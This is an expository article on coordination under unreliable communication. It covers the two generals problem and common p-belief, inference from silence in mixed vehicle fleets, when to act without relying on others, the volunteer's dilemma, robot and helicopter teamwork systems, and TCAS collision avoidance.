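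The table gives the payoffs if the enemy is unprepared, with North's first. If the enemy is prepared, anyone who attacks gets −9 and anyone who stays put gets 0.

| | South attacks | South stays put |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North attacks | 1, 1 | −9, 0 |
| North stays put | 0, −9 | 0, 0 |

With these numbers, attacking is worthwhile only if a general is at least 90% sure the other will attack too. If South receives nothing, the probability that the enemy is prepared is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01), or about 92%, so he does not attack.

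Suppose North has sent her message and received no confirmation. Either her message was lost (probability 1%), or it arrived and the confirmation was lost (0.99%). There is therefore a 50.3% chance that South has received nothing and will stay put, so North stays put as well. If South has received the first message but nothing after it, his confirmation was probably lost. In that case North is staying put, so he does too. The same reasoning applies after any number of messages, so the generals choose the safe action even though an average of 99 messages get through when the enemy is unprepared.

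The result assumes perfectly rational players, and real people would probably stop reasoning long before the ninety-ninth step. But it does not depend much on the details of the story. *Faulty Communication* (Morris, 2000) finds that it still holds with more realistic timing and more than two players.

### Common p-belief

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, replaced knowledge with belief at a high enough probability. A fact is common p-belief if all the players consider it at least p likely, all of them consider it at least p likely that the others do too, and so on at every further level. There are infinitely many levels, but to check them all it is enough to find one event that has happened and that, whenever it happens, makes everyone at least p sure both that it has happened and that the fact is true.

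Suppose that North sends one message and South's computer sends no confirmation. When the message arrives, South is certain that it has, North is 99% sure, and both know that the enemy is unprepared. The enemy's unpreparedness is then common 99%-belief, above the 90% they need, so each can attack expecting the other to do the same. They attack together in 89.1% of all cases, compared with 90% under perfect communication, and North attacks alone in 0.9%.

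The automatic confirmations therefore did harm. When no reply is due, North hears nothing and is still 99% sure that South has the message, but when a reply is due and doesn't come, she is less than 50% sure.

If the penalty for attacking alone were 999 instead of 9, each general would need to be 99.9% sure, and a single message would no longer be enough. North could send it three times. If the losses are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is one in a million, and she still needs no reply.

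Monderer and Samet's work implies that this method applies widely. If each player would strictly prefer to follow a plan, given common knowledge of the situation and that the others follow it, then common p-belief is enough for some p below 100%. Common p-belief requires that both players believe the fact with probability at least p, that both believe with probability at least p that both believe it, and so on. A chain of beliefs that alternates between the players is not enough. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) constructs cases in which she believes the fact, he believes that she believes it, she believes that he believes that she believes it, and so on, all with 99% probability, yet the fact is never common belief even at 51%.

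The guarantee also covers only choices from a finite list. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, two friends want to meet at one end of a street if it's dry and at the other if it's wet, but may stop anywhere in between. One sees the weather and the other has a forecast that is right 99% of the time. Each shifts their planned spot a little towards where the other might go by mistake, then adjusts for the other doing the same, and every round of this reasoning shrinks the distance between their dry and wet meeting points by 2%. They end up choosing the same spot whatever the weather. This is a reason to give agents a short list of manoeuvres, such as left or right, rather than let them negotiate an exact path.

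Coordination is in one respect easier for drivers than for generals, because a collision hurts both drivers, while a general who stays put loses nothing when the other attacks alone. If each side loses 9 when a joint action fails, whoever caused the failure, the confidence needed to act falls from 90% to 9/19, or about 47%. North is 49.7% sure that South has her message even when no confirmation comes, so she can attack. Confirmations no longer prevent the attack, although they still don't produce certainty.

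### What silence means in a mixed fleet

In the two generals problem, each general at least knows that the other exists and can read. In a mixed fleet, a car that gets no reply may be dealing with a non-member, a member that missed the request, a member whose answer got lost, or a member that ignored the request.

*Silence* (Goren and Moses, 2018) sets out when an agent can learn something for certain from not receiving a message. If a reliable sender would have reported a problem, its silence proves that there is no problem. If the sender may have failed, its silence proves only that there is no problem or that the sender has failed. Certainty is still possible if the number of failures has a known limit. For example, if at most two roadside units can be out of order and three would each have reported an obstacle, silence from all three proves that the road is clear. Non-members act like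 failed senders, and nobody can put a useful limit on their number, so silence from ten passing cars does not prove that the road is clear.

A sender can still calculate the probability that a car that hasn't replied is a non-member. Suppose a share p of cars are members, each message is lost independently with probability ℓ, and members answer every request they receive. The sender hears from a member only if both the request and the reply arrive, so it fails to hear from a member with probability s = 1 − (1 − ℓ)². It never hears from a non-member. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a car that hasn't replied is a non-member is (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p × s].

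| Adoption rate | 1% of messages lost | 10% lost | 30% lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4% | 99.9% | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| 25% | 99.3% | 94.0% | 85.5% |
| 50% | 98.0% | 84.0% | 66.2% |
| 90% | 84.8% | 36.9% | 17.9% |

The loss rates are assumptions, since real ones vary with distance, traffic and obstacles. At low adoption the loss rate hardly matters, and a car that gets no answer should switch to its fallback mode. At 90% adoption and 10% loss, a car that doesn't answer is probably a member, so it is worth asking again. The probability that it is a non-member rises to 75% after two unanswered requests and to 94% after three.

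Asking again helps less if something blocks every message. If 5% of members have a broken radio or are behind a lorry, then at 90% adoption the probability that an agent that doesn't reply is a non-member never rises above 69%, however often the sender asks.

If the request carries the warning, the main question for the sender is whether the other car now has it. At 90% adoption and 10% loss, the probability that it does is 81% before the sender listens for a reply and 30% after it hears none. At 25% adoption and the same loss rate, the probability falls from 22.5% to 2.8%. If every car were a member, the probability after silence would be 47%. North is in that position in the electronic mail game with a loss rate of 10%. She is worse off in a mixed fleet because South may not be able to read the message.

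None of this applies to a broadcast that asks for no reply, because members and non-members are equally silent. Routine position broadcasts are more useful for identifying non-members, since a nearby member will almost always be heard within a second, even if half of its broadcasts are lost. At 90% adoption, a car that has been silent for that long has a 99% chance of being a non-member, again if losses are independent. But the listener must be able to see the car to notice that it is silent, so A cannot make this inference about C while C is still behind the bend.

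### Evidence of receipt

A sender can look for several kinds of evidence that another agent has received a warning, and they prove different things.

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry in a register of members | The agent had the equipment when it registered | Whether it is nearby and its radio works |
| Regular beacon | Presence: it is nearby and can send | Whether it can receive, and has received this warning |
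| Directed acknowledgement | Delivery: the message reached its equipment | Whether a driver or program took it in |
| Reply that repeats or answers the content | Some understanding, and perhaps an intention | Whether it will do what it has agreed to |
| Visible reaction | Compliance so far: it is slowing down or turning | Why, and whether it will continue |

A sender can use a register mainly to choose which row of the Bayes table applies. If one in ten registered radios is out of order, the sender should treat a registered car as it would a random car at 90% adoption.

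A vehicle that sends beacons may have no way to receive a warning and show it to its driver. In the Ann Arbor trial, where many vehicles had send-only boxes, this was true of six in seven vehicles sending beacons.

A radio can acknowledge a warning that its owner never sees. Even a person who replies may be answering a different message from the one the sender intended. The helicopter crew near Washington answered the controller promptly but had not received the words "pass behind that". If the controller had required them to repeat the instruction, he might have noticed that those words were missing, although with 17 seconds left there was little time to correct it.

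Understanding is even harder to establish when the receiver is an AI agent built on a language model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists agents that ignore a message, forget it, or read a prohibition as an instruction. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the meaning of messages can also drift over several exchanges without an obvious error at any step. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) offers a partial remedy, a programming language that guarantees that agents will not get stuck waiting for each other's messages but cannot guarantee what a model does with a message it receives.

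A sensible-looking conversation is also weak evidence. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (2026) cites work by Lowe and colleagues showing that a signal can carry information about its sender without affecting the receiver. To test whether a message affects the receiver, an experimenter has to withhold or change it and see whether the receiver acts differently.

A manoeuvre can fail even when both sides sincerely agree to it. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, simulated lane changes on a highway. To change lanes, a car sent a request every tenth of a second until the car in its way answered, and gave up after one second without an answer. Once it had an answer, it sent confirmations at the same rate until the manoeuvre ended or timed out.

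Hardly any negotiations failed, partly because the simulated radios lost few messages and manoeuvres had to be at least 500 metres apart. Yet on a road without obstacles, 43% to 59% of the coordinated lane changes failed when cars assumed that surrounding traffic would keep a constant speed. Almost all of these failures came after both cars had agreed, mostly because the traffic behaved unexpectedly. When cars could use other vehicles' planned movements, the failure rate fell to between 15% and 21%. An answer is therefore good evidence that the other car has agreed, but a car changing lanes still has to keep watching the traffic around it.

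Watching also works with non-members. If C slows down before the tree, A doesn't need to know whether C's driver got a warning, saw the hazard lights or is just cautious. But this evidence comes late. By the time C's driver has reacted and A can see C start to brake, C is 27 metres from the tree and needs 35 to stop.

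## When an agent should act without relying on others

An agent that waits to see whether another has reacted may find out too late to step in, so it often has to decide on a probability. Let L be the loss if nobody acts, c the cost of acting, d the extra harm if two agents act, and q the probability that another agent acts. An agent that acts pays c for certain and causes d with probability q, so its expected cost is c + qd. If it waits, its expected cost is (1 − q)L. Acting is better when c + qd is less than (1 − q)L, which is the same as

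q < (L − c) / (L + d).

The channel helps only if the other agent is a member (probability m), receives the warning (r) and acts on it (a). An agent that doesn't receive the warning may still notice the danger and act, with probability u. The probability that the other agent acts is therefore q = mra + (1 − mr)u.

This example uses L = 100 and c = 1 and ignores unaided action for now. If m and r are both 0.95 and a is 0.9, then q is 0.81.

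| Extra harm if two act (d) | Act if q is below | Expected cost of acting | Expected cost of waiting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 | 19 |
| 50 | 0.66 | 42 | 19 |
| 400 | 0.20 | 326 | 19 |

The agent should act only in the first case, although in all three the other agent fails to act about one time in five.

The right choice changes with the adoption rate. If r and a stay the same but only 25% of agents are members, q falls to 0.21 and the agent should also act when d is 50. At 4% adoption, q is 0.03 and the agent should act in all three cases. When d is 50, the agent should switch from acting to waiting at 77% adoption. Software tuned in a fleet made up almost entirely of members would therefore wait too often in a mixed one.

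The adoption rate at which an agent should switch from acting to waiting depends on how often non-members notice the danger without the warning and act. If they do so 30% of the time, the switch comes at 63% adoption, and for d = 400 the agent should wait at every adoption rate.

An unanswered message can also reverse the decision. With 90% adoption and 10% of messages lost, the chance that the other car has the warning falls from 81% to 30% when no reply comes. If that car acts on nine warnings in ten, q falls from 0.73 to 0.27, which is enough to change the decision from waiting to acting when d is 50.

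### Harmless, costly and dangerous duplication

When duplication is harmless, the threshold is 1 − c/L, and an agent should act unless it is almost certain that another will. Examples are slowing down before a blind bend and reporting a fallen tree to a server that discards duplicate reports. To reach a threshold of 0.99 through the channel alone, membership, delivery and compliance would each have to be above 99%. Asking first gains little, because even an agent that could learn at no cost what the other will do, and so act only when necessary, would have an average cost of 0.19 and save only 0.81 compared with always acting.

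A duplicate action can waste something valuable but still leave everyone better off than if nobody had acted. For example, when two rescue robots go to the same survivor, another survivor is left waiting. With d = 50, finding out what the other agent will do is worth up to 18.6, because the agent would otherwise wait and sometimes be wrong. It should be willing to send a second message or watch for a few seconds to find out.

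Duplication is dangerous when two agents acting does at least as much harm as neither acting. Suppose two cars meet head-on on a single-lane road with one lay-by. One of them has to pull into it, but if both do, they collide. The rule still picks the less bad option, but that option can be very bad. With d = 400 and q = 0.81, waiting has an expected loss of 19, while one agent acting alone could have solved the problem with a loss of 1.

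The rule also treats q as fixed, but the other agent may be using the same rule. If both estimate q at 0.81 and wait, the true value is zero because neither will act. If both foresee this, both act. Two identical agents with the same information can reach a stable result only by acting at random, each with a probability equal to the threshold. With d = 400, each acts 20% of the time, so neither acts in 64% of cases and both act in 4%.

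Fixed roles remove the symmetry. If the rule is that the car going downhill pulls in, and each driver independently follows it nine times in ten, failures fall from 68% of cases to 18%. When one driver is a non-member, the roles have to follow from something both drivers can see, like the slope of the road, because the non-member can't receive a role sent over the channel. Two members can receive their roles electronically, as when two airliners' computers send one aircraft up and the other down.

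The alternative is an action that is safe whatever the other agent does. Suppose that braking hard carries a fixed loss of 10, prevents 80% of the loss if the other driver does nothing, and does no further harm if the other driver pulls in. Its expected loss is about 14, compared with 19 for waiting and 326 for pulling in. Braking is worse than a well-coordinated manoeuvre, but it doesn't depend on an agreement that may not exist.

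### The volunteer's dilemma

Larger groups have the same difficulty even when duplication is harmless. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models diffusion of responsibility as a game. Each of N players receives a benefit U if at least one of them acts, and each player who acts loses a smaller amount K. If nobody acts, everyone gets nothing. Acting is a player's best choice only if nobody else acts.

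In the symmetric equilibrium, each player acts with a probability p that makes acting and staying out equally good. Acting yields U − K for certain. Staying out yields U unless all the other N − 1 players stay out. The expected payoffs are equal when (1 − p)^(N−1) = K/U, so the chance that nobody acts is (K/U)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows this chance when K is a tenth of U.

| Players | Chance that each acts | Chance that nobody acts |
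| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 90% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 44% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% |
| 50 | 4.6% | 9.5% |

For any one player, the chance that somebody else acts is always 90%, the threshold in the decision rule. Adding players doesn't raise this chance, because each player then acts less often. Each player is therefore also less likely to act in the 10% of cases where nobody else does, so the chance that nobody acts rises towards 10%. On average each player gets U − K, which is no more than they would get by acting every time.

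In Bergstrom (2012), *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, several people may volunteer but only one is selected to do the job, so no effort is wasted. The chance that nobody volunteers still grows with the size of the group.

People do better than the theory predicts. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) found that individuals volunteered less in larger laboratory groups, but the share of groups with no volunteer fell as groups grew. Random noise in people's choices can explain this. If each person has at least a 10% chance of acting for whatever reason, a group of 50 fails at most about 0.5% of the time. Software that computed the equilibrium exactly would lack this protection.

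Differences between players also help, though not in the way the equilibrium suggests. Suppose one player loses 10% of the benefit by acting and the other loses 50%. In equilibrium, each player's probability of acting has to make the *other* indifferent, so the player who loses more acts 90% of the time and the one who loses less only 50%. *Cooperation in an asymmetric volunteer's dilemma game* reports that such counterintuitive predictions fail in experiments. Subjects' choices fit better with Schelling's theory of focal points, in which people coordinate on whichever solution stands out, though some diffusion of responsibility remained. *Heterogeneous Groups Overcome the Diffusion of Responsibility Problem in the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann and Przepiorka, 2018) reaches the conclusion in its title. Agents can use a visible difference, such as who is nearest to the hazard, to settle who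 acts without sending a message, and agents outside the channel can use it too.

The result also depends on the cost of volunteering. In *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025), this cost falls exponentially with the number of volunteers. If it starts low enough, larger groups can become more likely to succeed.

A designer who controls all the agents can avoid much of the problem. Each of Diekmann's players counts only their own loss. If every agent instead counts the whole group's loss, the best probability of acting, p, satisfies (1 − p)^(N−1) = K/(NU). With the same costs, the chance that nobody acts then stays below 1% at every group size, even without coordination. In a mixed fleet, the designer controls only the members, and the other agents may still leave the job to them.

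### Backups that fail together

So far we have assumed that agents fail independently. If each agent fails to act 19% of the time, then under that assumption five agents all fail about once in 4,000 cases. But agents on the same channel can fail together, because a jammed band, a hill or a software error can stop all of them.

Suppose a shared fault stops every agent 5% of the time, and separate faults the rest of the time keep each agent's overall failure rate at 19%.

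| Agents that could act | All fail, independent faults | All fail, with a 5% shared fault |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 19% | 19% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 0.69% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 0.025% | 5.0% |

With the shared fault, a second agent still helps a lot, but the third, fourth and fifth together add only about two percentage points. Testing the agents one at a time would give the same 19% in either column.

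A shared fault can reverse the decision even when duplication is harmless. An agent with four others nearby would calculate q as 99.9% if it assumed their faults were independent, and would leave the job to them. With the shared fault, q is 95%, below the 99% threshold, so the agent should act.

A backup is therefore most useful when it relies on something different from the system it backs up. At the fallen tree, a warning triangle still works if the radio fails, and a driver who sees the tree can respond without either warning.

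### Telling teammates and taking over from them

Tambe's *Towards Flexible Teamwork* describes failures among simulated helicopter pilots that relied on each other too much. The pilots flew in a military training simulator and coordinated through plans programmers had written for particular situations. One scout crashed into a hillside, and its company waited indefinitely for the scout's report. In another case, a commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone without telling anyone. Two companies also shared a radio channel by accident, which caused interference. One commander's first message was lost, and that company never set off.

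Tambe's solution builds on Cohen and Levesque's theory of joint intentions, which counts cars in a convoy as a team but not cars in ordinary traffic, although both coordinate. Team members have a joint commitment to a goal if they mutually believe that it hasn't been achieved, mutually know that they all want it, and mutually believe that each will keep pursuing it until they all know that it is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. A member who privately discovers that one of these is true may stop pursuing the goal, but must then try to make sure that the rest of the team knows, which the commander who flew home failed to do.

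In Tambe's STEAM system, a leader starts a joint task by broadcasting a request, and repeats it if the team hasn't committed within a time limit. The other members confirm in turn, and nobody begins until everyone has. Repeating the request solves the problem of a lost first message, but the protocol can't create full mutual belief over an unreliable channel, as Tambe acknowledges. A real team has to rely on something weaker, like common p-belief.

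Confirming everything would also flood the radio. STEAM therefore sends a message only if

τ × C_mt > C_c,

where τ is the probability that some teammates don't already know the fact, C_mt is the cost of their carrying on uninformed, and C_c is the cost of the message. This is the decision rule for harmless duplication, with telling as the action and 1 − τ as q. In good visibility the pilots don't announce that they have passed a waypoint, since everyone can see it and little depends on it. They do announce enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen them, because a pilot who hasn't could die.

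If the pilot isn't sure that an event ends the task, the decision to send the message must also account for the risk of a false alarm. If δ is the probability that the event ends the task and C_n is the nuisance penalty for a false alarm, the pilot sends the message only if δ × τ × C_mt is greater than C_c + (1 − δ)C_n. Otherwise, the pilot can send a weaker message that reports a threat to the task without calling it off.

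STEAM also has a procedure for replacing a member who fails. The program lists which roles a task needs, and whether it needs all of them or any one. If an essential role is empty, each agent looks for a team member, possibly itself, who can fill it and whose current job is not just as essential. The replacement announces the change to the whole team and drops its old duties.

Tambe compared three teams of four helicopters under six sets of conditions. The team that used the rule completed its mission in all six. A team that always communicated also succeeded but sent 10 to 20 times as many messages, and with more than six helicopters its simulation could no longer run in real time. A team that communicated very little got stuck on the way to the battle or was stranded once there. In a separate transport mission, a nearly silent team succeeded with one or two messages when nothing unexpected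 happened, but it went wrong when Tambe made some helicopters late for the rendezvous.

*The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) measures how far STEAM is from the best possible policy. In its model, an escort helicopter destroys a radar that a transport helicopter has been flying low to avoid. The escort must decide whether to tell the transport that it can now fly higher and faster. The penalty for sending a message and the chance that the transport sees the radar destroyed both vary from 0 to 1.

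Compared with a policy that computes the best decision at the moment the radar is destroyed, always telling loses 0.161 units of reward on average and never telling loses 0.160. STEAM loses 0.063 or 0.083, depending on how harmful its designer assumes a misunderstanding to be. Its main weakness is that it makes the same decision throughout a given set of conditions. The better policy's decision also depends on how far the transport still has to fly, so it may send a high-penalty message early in the journey but not near the end.

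A search through all possible policies found a further improvement. When the transport is likely to see the explosion, the escort should wait one step and speak only if the transport is still flying slowly. The gain is small, 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most, and the model includes only two agents and assumes that the message always arrives. But the method doesn't need a reply, so an agent can use it with a non-member if it can watch the non-member and has some other way to warn it.

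Parker's ALLIANCE system for robots goes further and lets a robot take over a job without negotiating. Parker (1998), in *ALLIANCE*, assumes that radios can fail and that a broken robot may be unable to report that it is broken. Each robot keeps a number, called its motivation, for every task it can do:

1. The motivation starts at zero and rises quickly while the task needs doing and no other robot says that it is doing it.
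2. When another robot first announces that it has started the task, the motivation drops back to zero and then rises slowly.
3. If the announcements stop, or if the other robot takes longer than a set time, the fast rate returns.
4. When the motivation passes a threshold, the robot starts the task and announces this.

As an illustration, a robot might start a task when its motivation reaches 100. If motivation rises by 20 a second when no teammate has claimed the task and by 2 a second when one has, the robot would start after 5 seconds in the first case and wait up to 50 in the second. Each teammate can reset the robot's motivation only once, so a teammate that keeps announcing a task it is failing to do can't block the others forever. A robot also gives up its own task after failing for long enough, and does so sooner if another robot has taken over.

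In Parker's example, two robots unload a truck. Robot A's camera gets dirty, so it can't find any more boxes, but it doesn't detect the problem and keeps trying. A is now a non-responding member whose messages look normal. Robot B detects the failure by noticing that no boxes are arriving, and eventually takes over.

*Adaptive Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Teams*, by Parker, describes a test of this with two robots pushing a long box, one at each end. When the experimenters switched one off, the remaining robot paused for 5 to 8 seconds and then pushed the two ends alternately. It went back to pushing one end when they returned its partner. When they replaced the partner with a slower, six-legged robot, the remaining robot pushed less often, which kept the box roughly straight. These were demonstrations, with over 30 runs, and Parker reports no failure rate. In a later version, L-ALLIANCE, robots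 learn how long to wait. Each robot gives a teammate about as long as it would expect to need itself, based on its average time in recent attempts plus one standard deviation.

Waiting works because a lack of results is evidence that no other agent is acting. Suppose q starts at 0.81 and an agent that is acting would produce a visible result within five seconds 80% of the time. If nothing has happened after five seconds, q falls to 0.46, and after ten seconds it falls to 0.15. The agent should then act even when d is 400. But waiting works only if the loss does not grow in the meantime, and a car at 80 km/h travels 111 metres in five seconds. Parker also excludes tasks in which one robot's action undoes another's. ALLIANCE is therefore a good model for clearing a tree off the road, but not for deciding which car should swerve.

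### When to stop repeating a warning

Each repeat of a radio warning uses airtime and can interfere with other messages. A common solution is for each radio that receives a new warning to wait for a short random time and count the copies it receives. If it has received, say, three copies, it doesn't repeat the warning. Otherwise, it does.

This rule adjusts to the adoption rate without measuring it. If 50 cars are within range of each other and 4% are members, only two have radios. The count never reaches three, so the member that receives the warning repeats it. At 90% adoption, about two of the 45 members repeat the warning and the rest stay silent.

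The loss of coverage is often small. If all radios have the same range, repeating a message from the edge of the sender's range adds 61% to the area covered. Repeating it from a random place within that range adds 41% on average, and each further repeat adds less.

However, a radio counts the copies it receives at its own location, and the warning may be needed elsewhere. If three cars on A's side of the hill have repeated the warning, a fourth car near the crest will stay silent even if it is the only one that could reach B. The same hill obstructs all three copies, so they help little more than one would. Designers can reduce this problem by giving cars further from the sender a shorter wait, so that they repeat the warning first. They also need to restart the process periodically, since a car that arrives ten minutes later has heard none of the earlier copies.

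### One responsible agent or several

Some designers prefer to put one agent in charge so that no agent can leave the job to another. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, prove a result that seems to support this choice. They call an agent responsible for an outcome if it had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. They use "diffusion of responsibility" to mean that two or more agents are responsible for the same outcome. In this sense, diffusion is a property of how a group makes decisions, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma the term describes how people behave.

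Suppose A decides whether to put out a warning triangle, and B decides after seeing what A did. If neither puts one out, both are responsible, because either could have done it. Naumov and Tao show that two agents can rule out shared responsibility only if one of them is a dictator, able from the start to bring about any outcome alone. With more agents, every path must lead to a point where one agent can decide the outcome alone, which they call an elected dictatorship.

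If an earlier agent could have steered the group away from an outcome and a later agent could also have avoided it, both are responsible. To prevent shared responsibility, no earlier choice may rule out any option, so some agent ends up with every option still open. With two agents, one of them can always win the game of reaching that position first, so that agent was a dictator from the start.

But the theorem is about who could have prevented a failure, not how often failures happen. A backup is useful because a second agent can prevent the harm, and Naumov and Tao count that as diffusion. Removing all diffusion would therefore remove every backup of this kind.

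Whether that is worthwhile depends on d. Take L = 100 and c = 1 again, and suppose that each agent succeeds in acting 90% of the time, with independent failures. In the third design below, the backup watches the assigned agent and steps in if that agent seems to have failed. The backup notices 90% of failures and mistakes 2% of successes for failures. The table gives the expected cost to the pair, including the cost of acting.

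| Design | d = 0 | d = 50 | d = 400 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One assigned agent, no backup | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| Both try to act every time | 2.8 | 43.3 | 326.8 |
| Assigned agent with a watching backup | 2.9 | 3.7 | 9.4 |

A single agent does better than two that both try whenever d is above 10, so the objection is right about most costly duplication and all dangerous duplication, but wrong about harmless duplication. In every column, a backup that watches first does nearly as well as the better of the other two arrangements, or outperforms it, but it needs time to watch. At d = 400 its advantage is small and disappears if the false alarm rate rises from 2% to 3%.

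Naumov and Tao also assume that agents move in turn and see all earlier moves. They point out that a majority vote by paper ballot avoids both diffusion and dictatorship. A vote can create the opposite problem, a responsibility gap, in which something goes wrong and no single agent could have guaranteed a better result. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) shows that making agents move in a fixed order can close some gaps but can't remove existing diffusion. It also proves that checking a system for diffusion is computationally hard in general, even when each agent acts only once.

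One of their examples shows why responsibility in this sense is a poor guide to who should act. A driver brakes at a yellow light, and a lorry behind, too heavy to stop in time, hits the car. The car's driver is responsible, despite trying to obey the law, because driving on would have prevented the crash. The lorry driver isn't responsible, because by that point they could do nothing to prevent it.

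An assigned agent must also learn of its assignment. If the assignment is sent over the channel, the probability that the agent acts in the earlier example falls from 0.9 to 0.81, and the expected loss from relying on it alone rises from 10.9 to 19.6. Choosing only among agents that have confirmed receipt removes most of this increase. Parker's robots handle the remaining cases better than systems that award each task to the best bidder and assume that the winner will finish it, because the robots keep checking whether the work is getting done.

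## Coordinated manoeuvres with an agent that may not respond

Parker's robots wait to see whether a teammate acts, but two aircraft on a collision course can't. Their pilots have less than a minute, and if each climbs because the other has not yet moved, the aircraft may still collide. Airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) for this situation. The current version, TCAS II, has to protect an aircraft from aircraft whose pilots follow TCAS, aircraft whose pilots ignore it, and aircraft that don't have it. Engineers have estimated the risk in all three cases.

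### How TCAS II works

Once a second, TCAS sends a radio query to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radios that reply automatically to such queries, including those from ground radar. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and most replies also contain the other aircraft's altitude (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*). TCAS can also estimate the bearing, but not accurately enough to choose between a left and a right turn, so it only tells pilots to climb, descend or limit their vertical speed.

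TCAS extends both aircraft's current paths in straight lines and works out how soon they will be closest and how far apart they will be. If it predicts a collision within 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, a voice in the cockpit calls "traffic, traffic" and the crew start looking for the other aircraft. If the danger persists, TCAS issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, an instruction such as "climb, climb" that the pilot carries out by hand.

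To choose between climbing and descending, TCAS calculates where each would take its own aircraft. The calculation assumes that the pilot starts to respond after five seconds and accelerates at 0.25 g to a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute, while the other aircraft continues on its current path. TCAS picks the direction that gives more separation, then the gentlest manoeuvre in that direction that gives enough separation, for example 400 feet.

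Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude, 25 seconds from collision. A pilot who responds as TCAS assumes will have climbed about 460 feet by the time they meet. If the other pilot descends in the same way, the aircraft pass about 920 feet apart, but if both climb, they are still at the same altitude.

The data link between the transponders prevents two aircraft from both climbing or both descending. Every aircraft with TCAS has a transponder with a unique 24-bit address, and the aircraft with the lower address leads. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025), the leader chooses first and sends either "do not climb" or "do not descend", and the follower picks any manoeuvre that complies. If both have already chosen to climb, the follower switches to a descent. The addresses are fixed before take-off, so the two computers never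 have to negotiate which aircraft gives way.

The aircraft coordinate the direction of their manoeuvres but not the size. Each computer calculates its manoeuvre as if the other aircraft will not manoeuvre, so it instructs its own pilot to provide all the separation needed. The separation should therefore be enough if only one pilot responds, and is about twice what is needed if both do.

### Aircraft without TCAS

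An aircraft without TCAS can still have a transponder that reports its altitude. TCAS on the equipped aircraft then follows the same steps, except that it has no other TCAS unit to send a direction to. The other aircraft's transponder answers queries automatically, so its pilot doesn't have to understand or agree to anything.

TCAS can't issue a resolution advisory against an aircraft whose transponder doesn't report altitude, and it can't detect an aircraft that has no working transponder. Some gliders and ultralights carry no electronics, so other pilots have to see and avoid them. Regulators limit the problem by requiring altitude-reporting transponders on large aircraft, near large airports and above 10,000 feet.

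The pilot of an aircraft without TCAS may also act to avoid a collision. Near Boston in April 2005, a pilot descended on an instruction from TCAS. The other aircraft, which had no TCAS, began to descend at about the same time, presumably to avoid the danger its pilot had seen. TCAS then issued an instruction to descend faster, and the other aircraft descended faster too. TCAS did not change its instruction to a climb until the two were passing each other, about 100 feet apart vertically and 0.3 nautical miles horizontally. Each pilot's action was sensible on its own, but the two actions conflicted, and the aircraft had no data link to coordinate them.

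### The risk in each case

Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar (2009), in *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1*, estimated the risks at MIT Lincoln Laboratory. They generated 500,000 artificial encounters from a statistical model based on nine months of US radar data, which contained 393,077 real encounters. They simulated each artificial encounter with different equipment and pilot responses, and counted near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Without TCAS, these happened in about three encounters per thousand.

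The risk ratio is the risk with TCAS divided by the risk without it. The table gives this ratio for version 7.1 of the software when the first aircraft's pilot responds exactly as TCAS assumes. The European figures, which Espindle and colleagues reproduce for comparison, come from earlier simulations with a model of European traffic. The last column shows the highest ratio allowed under Annex 10, the international standard from ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency.

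| The other aircraft | US model | European model | ICAO limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Has TCAS, pilot follows it | 1.59% | 2.0% | 4% |
| Has TCAS, pilot ignores it | 9.61% | 20.2% | 32% |
| Has a transponder but no TCAS | 12.29% | 22.1% | 18% |

One aircraft with TCAS and a responsive pilot on its own removes about 80% to 90% of the risk. If the other pilot also responds, the remaining risk falls by a factor of six in the American model and ten in the European one.

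The European figure of 22.1% is above ICAO's limit, but this doesn't show that TCAS fails the standard, because the limit applies to a standard set of encounters and not to either of these models. ICAO allows more risk from a pilot who ignores TCAS than from an aircraft without TCAS, presumably because a computer may be slow to abandon a direction it has coordinated with an unresponsive aircraft. In the simulations, however, the aircraft without TCAS was slightly more dangerous. In the American model, this may be partly because that aircraft reported its altitude in steps of 100 feet, while aircraft with TCAS used steps of 25.

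The difference between the American and European results has more to do with how the other aircraft flies. In the American model, 60% to 75% of aircraft are in level flight, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one. TCAS predicts the path of a level aircraft more accurately. For the older version 7.0, the risk ratio against an aircraft without TCAS was 10.81% when that aircraft was level and 16.10% when it was not. Non-members are therefore safer to meet when their movements are predictable.

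Katz and colleagues report that TCAS cuts risk about 8-fold when one aircraft has it and 62-fold when both have it and respond. These factors match the American figures for version 7.0, so they are probably the same result rather than a second confirmation.

Mid-air collisions are too rare to provide a close check on the simulations. Jet airliners now have about one per 650 million flight hours; the rate was nearly a hundred times higher in 1970. Radar, procedures and training all improved over the same period, so nobody can attribute the whole fall to TCAS.

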